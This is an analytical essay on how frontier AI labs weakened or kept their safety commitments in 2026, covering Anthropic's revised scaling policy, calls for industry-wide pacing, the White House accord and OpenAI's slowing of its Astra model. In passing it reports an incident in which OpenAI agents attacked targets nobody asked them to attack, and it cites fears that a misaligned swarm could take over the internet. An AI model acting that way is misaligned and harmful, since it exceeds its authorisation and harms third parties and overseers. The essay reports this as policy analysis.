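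*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum, argues that this threshold comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months of research would produce almost three years' worth of progress before the halt began. The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies its own results, since self-improvement was the only one of the three fields in which no outsider had evaluated GPT-5.5. It proposes a halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has reached two months of work. If two months means about 330 working hours, public models would reach that point around the end of 2027 at the current rate of doubling.

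### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change was larger. The company wrote that its 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also treats this as a commitment to pause. By May 2025 the wording was more specific. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic undertook to monitor each model during training. If one proved as capable as a model that needed stronger security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was ready.

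Since 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the strongest precautions, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes when the company would still hold back.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
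|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | The same | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | The same, but Anthropic might lower the safeguards it requires | No commitment to delay |

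The last row describes the race that most worries the theorists, and it is the case in which Anthropic has dropped its promise. But the old promise was weaker than many people remember. Under a footnote in the 2025 policy, Anthropic could already lower its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The rewritten policy made this exception the normal case. Anthropic no longer has to justify carrying on, and it must delay only if it has good evidence about its lead or its rivals' precautions.

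Such evidence will be scarce near recursive self-improvement because the most important models are internal. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest security measures might also be impossible for one company, and Anthropic cites a finding by RAND that protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible". The first reason it gives in the policy itself is competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds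 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

An executive was blunter, telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The executive came close to directly admitting what the race models predict.

But Anthropic's argument goes further than those models. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three equal labs still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent. For one lab's pause to raise that chance, the labs that continued would have to be considerably more dangerous than the one that stopped. Anthropic may believe this about its competitors, but each of them could believe the same about Anthropic.

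Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Some conclude that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything, and many now expect the company to make an effort only where it won't interfere much with business. Mowshowitz thinks *The Wall Street Journal* oversimplified when it blamed competitive pressure, but was not wrong.

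The timing supports the critics, but less strongly than it first appears. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, according to the log of changes in Anthropic (2026). The rewrite then dropped that threshold. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, because the security it required had been in place since May 2025, but Anthropic would have had to explain publicly how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models.

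The next threshold in the 2025 policy was a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Such a model would have required, at a minimum, security good enough to stop theft by hostile states. By November 2026, Cotra judged that Anthropic had met its current definition of dramatic acceleration. If the older definition was similar, Anthropic might have had to pause within nine months of dropping its promise to do so, unless it had achieved that level of security or used the exception for careless rivals.

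The rewrite also added some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including internal models that do large-scale research without human direction. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust that elects most of its members must approve. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that could double the pace of progress and Anthropic has cut important details from the public version. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose. It already had that freedom, and the clarification doesn't commit it to anything. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has the appendix on competitors.

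### Calls for a rule that binds everyone

While the labs weakened their written promises, people who worked at them increasingly asked for limits that would apply to every lab at once. Semafor noted in its report on the rewrite that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories include senior leaders, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the head of Anthropic and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

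The statement calls for the means to slow down but doesn't propose a speed or a date. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in which nobody is willing to stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and could make matters worse if done badly. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

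Amodei's September essay offers a fuller plan. Amodei explains that two developments had changed his mind. One was the acceleration of research since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

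1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

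Anthropic committed to taking the first step alone but made the second depend on others, as one would expect in a stag hunt. The essay's sequel added the idea of a waiting period, which Patel's 90-day rule builds on.

Amodei argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He may be right, but as with the safety research in Gan's model, nobody has measured the benefit.

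### Trapped firms or comfortable leaders

Labs that feel trapped might make these appeals, but so might market leaders who would like the race to stop while they are in front. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a rule that slowed everyone equally would keep the current leaders ahead. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists other cynical explanations for the labs' caution that summer. They might have wanted to rein in their spending before going public, or they might have run short of chips.

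The kind of rule a lab supports is better evidence of its motives than its support for rules in general. A limit on the speed of capability research burdens the leader most, because the leader has the most research to give up. Audits and paperwork burden small firms more. An audit that cost $20m a year, for example, would take about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, but half that of a start-up with $40m in revenue.

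The labs' record on this test is mixed. Amodei's second step includes a limit on speed, which is hard to explain as a trick to burden small competitors. But small competitors have had reason to complain. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leading companies met officials at the White House in August 2026 to settle how the government would deal with frontier models, and that smaller labs were unhappy that the resulting rules stayed private. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a Future of Life Institute statement, welcomed the idea of inspectors inside the labs but warned governments not to give the companies protection from lawsuits in exchange.

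A firm can fear a catastrophe and still prefer the remedy that burdens it least. So the two explanations can both be true, and a lab's sincere alarm doesn't guarantee that the rules it drafts are good.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It does not limit how fast they can develop AI. President Trump signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

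Each company agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. For now they are voluntary and, in Trump's words, "morally binding", so a company that ignored them would be embarrassed but not fined.

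Amodei said at the meeting that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". Some of it is now more definite. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

An auditor may hesitate to displease the company that hires it. Anthropic's policy addresses this for its risk reports by excluding reviewers whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. If the accord's auditors meet a comparable standard, they could make it harder for a lab to neglect safety quietly. They would still have no authority to slow the lab down, and in Gan's model, labs use part of any gain in safety to go faster.

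### The case against Anthropic

Critics have directed most of their anger at Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety. On 18 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, public figures condemned what they called its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists signatories including the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, a co-founder of xAI, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and several winners of Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in its newsletter *AISN #86*.

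The institute supports the charge with a history of the company:

- Anthropic warned in 2023 that using advanced AI for AI research could speed up catastrophic risks, but in the same year a leaked presentation offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".
- Its share prospectus discloses that Claude writes over 90 percent of the company's code.
- It abandoned its promise to pause and removed tripwires for self-improvement.
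- It would not support California's AI safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and a leaked draft of its own bill would weaken the efforts of the states.

Tegmark adds that Anthropic boasts to prospective investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". If so, the company is promoting to them a capability it publicly calls dangerous, which is strong evidence that it expects investors to reward speed.

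Anthropic removed one threshold for automated research but kept the more important one, so the charge about tripwires is only half right. It did drop its commitment to stop at the threshold it kept, regardless of what its rivals did.

In September, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy by arguing that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The company therefore tries to show that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. This defence answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of recklessness. A lab can consistently believe that the race is dangerous and that it should take part, but it then has to show that its presence makes the race safer. Weakening its promises because of its rivals makes that claim harder to believe.

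Anthony Aguirre, the institute's other leading signatory, asked Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. With the second request, he implicitly conceded part of the company's argument, since a halt at Anthropic alone would not stop the others.

### Acts that cost a lab time

Statements cost little, and so do most of the measures that labs have taken so far.

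| Act | What it cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, April 2026 | Sales, with no evident loss of research time |
| Anthropic delays the initial training of a recent model to improve security | Some research time |
| OpenAI slows the development of Astra, August 2026 | At most about eight weeks before release |
| OpenAI puts off its stock listing, September 2026 | Possibly some money for chips |
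| Six companies sign the White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors' fees and staff time |
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators, October and November 2026 | Staff time and some secrecy |

Outside evaluators make it easier for rivals to trust a lab's promise to slow down, though they don't slow the lab themselves. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access like an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential details and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is the clearest case of a lab making a burdensome promise before its rivals did and at least one of them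 then doing something similar.

OpenAI's Astra is the best evidence that a written commitment can hold back a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal tests and expert assessments as the grounds. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model the company had placed there.

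OpenAI released Astra that same month, so the delay was at most 54 days, and less if the company had never planned an August release. If one of three evenly matched labs in Gan's model finished 54 days late, its chance of winning the prize would fall by about three percentage points. That is a real sacrifice, but a late release doesn't necessarily delay research by as much. If Willison's guess is right, OpenAI's researchers had been using Astra since late July, and their spending on coding agents was still high in late August. The company may have slowed work on Astra itself while still using it to speed up its other work.

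By 18 August, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had called for the slowdown, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to revise the document before any model became Critical, and the Hugging Face breach gave it good reason to tighten the rules. The new text will show whether OpenAI keeps, narrows or widens its allowance for careless rivals now that it has a Critical model of its own.

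The delays at both labs were responses to hacking or weak security. Customers, governments and the labs' own security staff can all recognise these dangers, and a stolen or misused model would quickly hurt its owner. Neither lab delayed a model because the model was too good at AI research.
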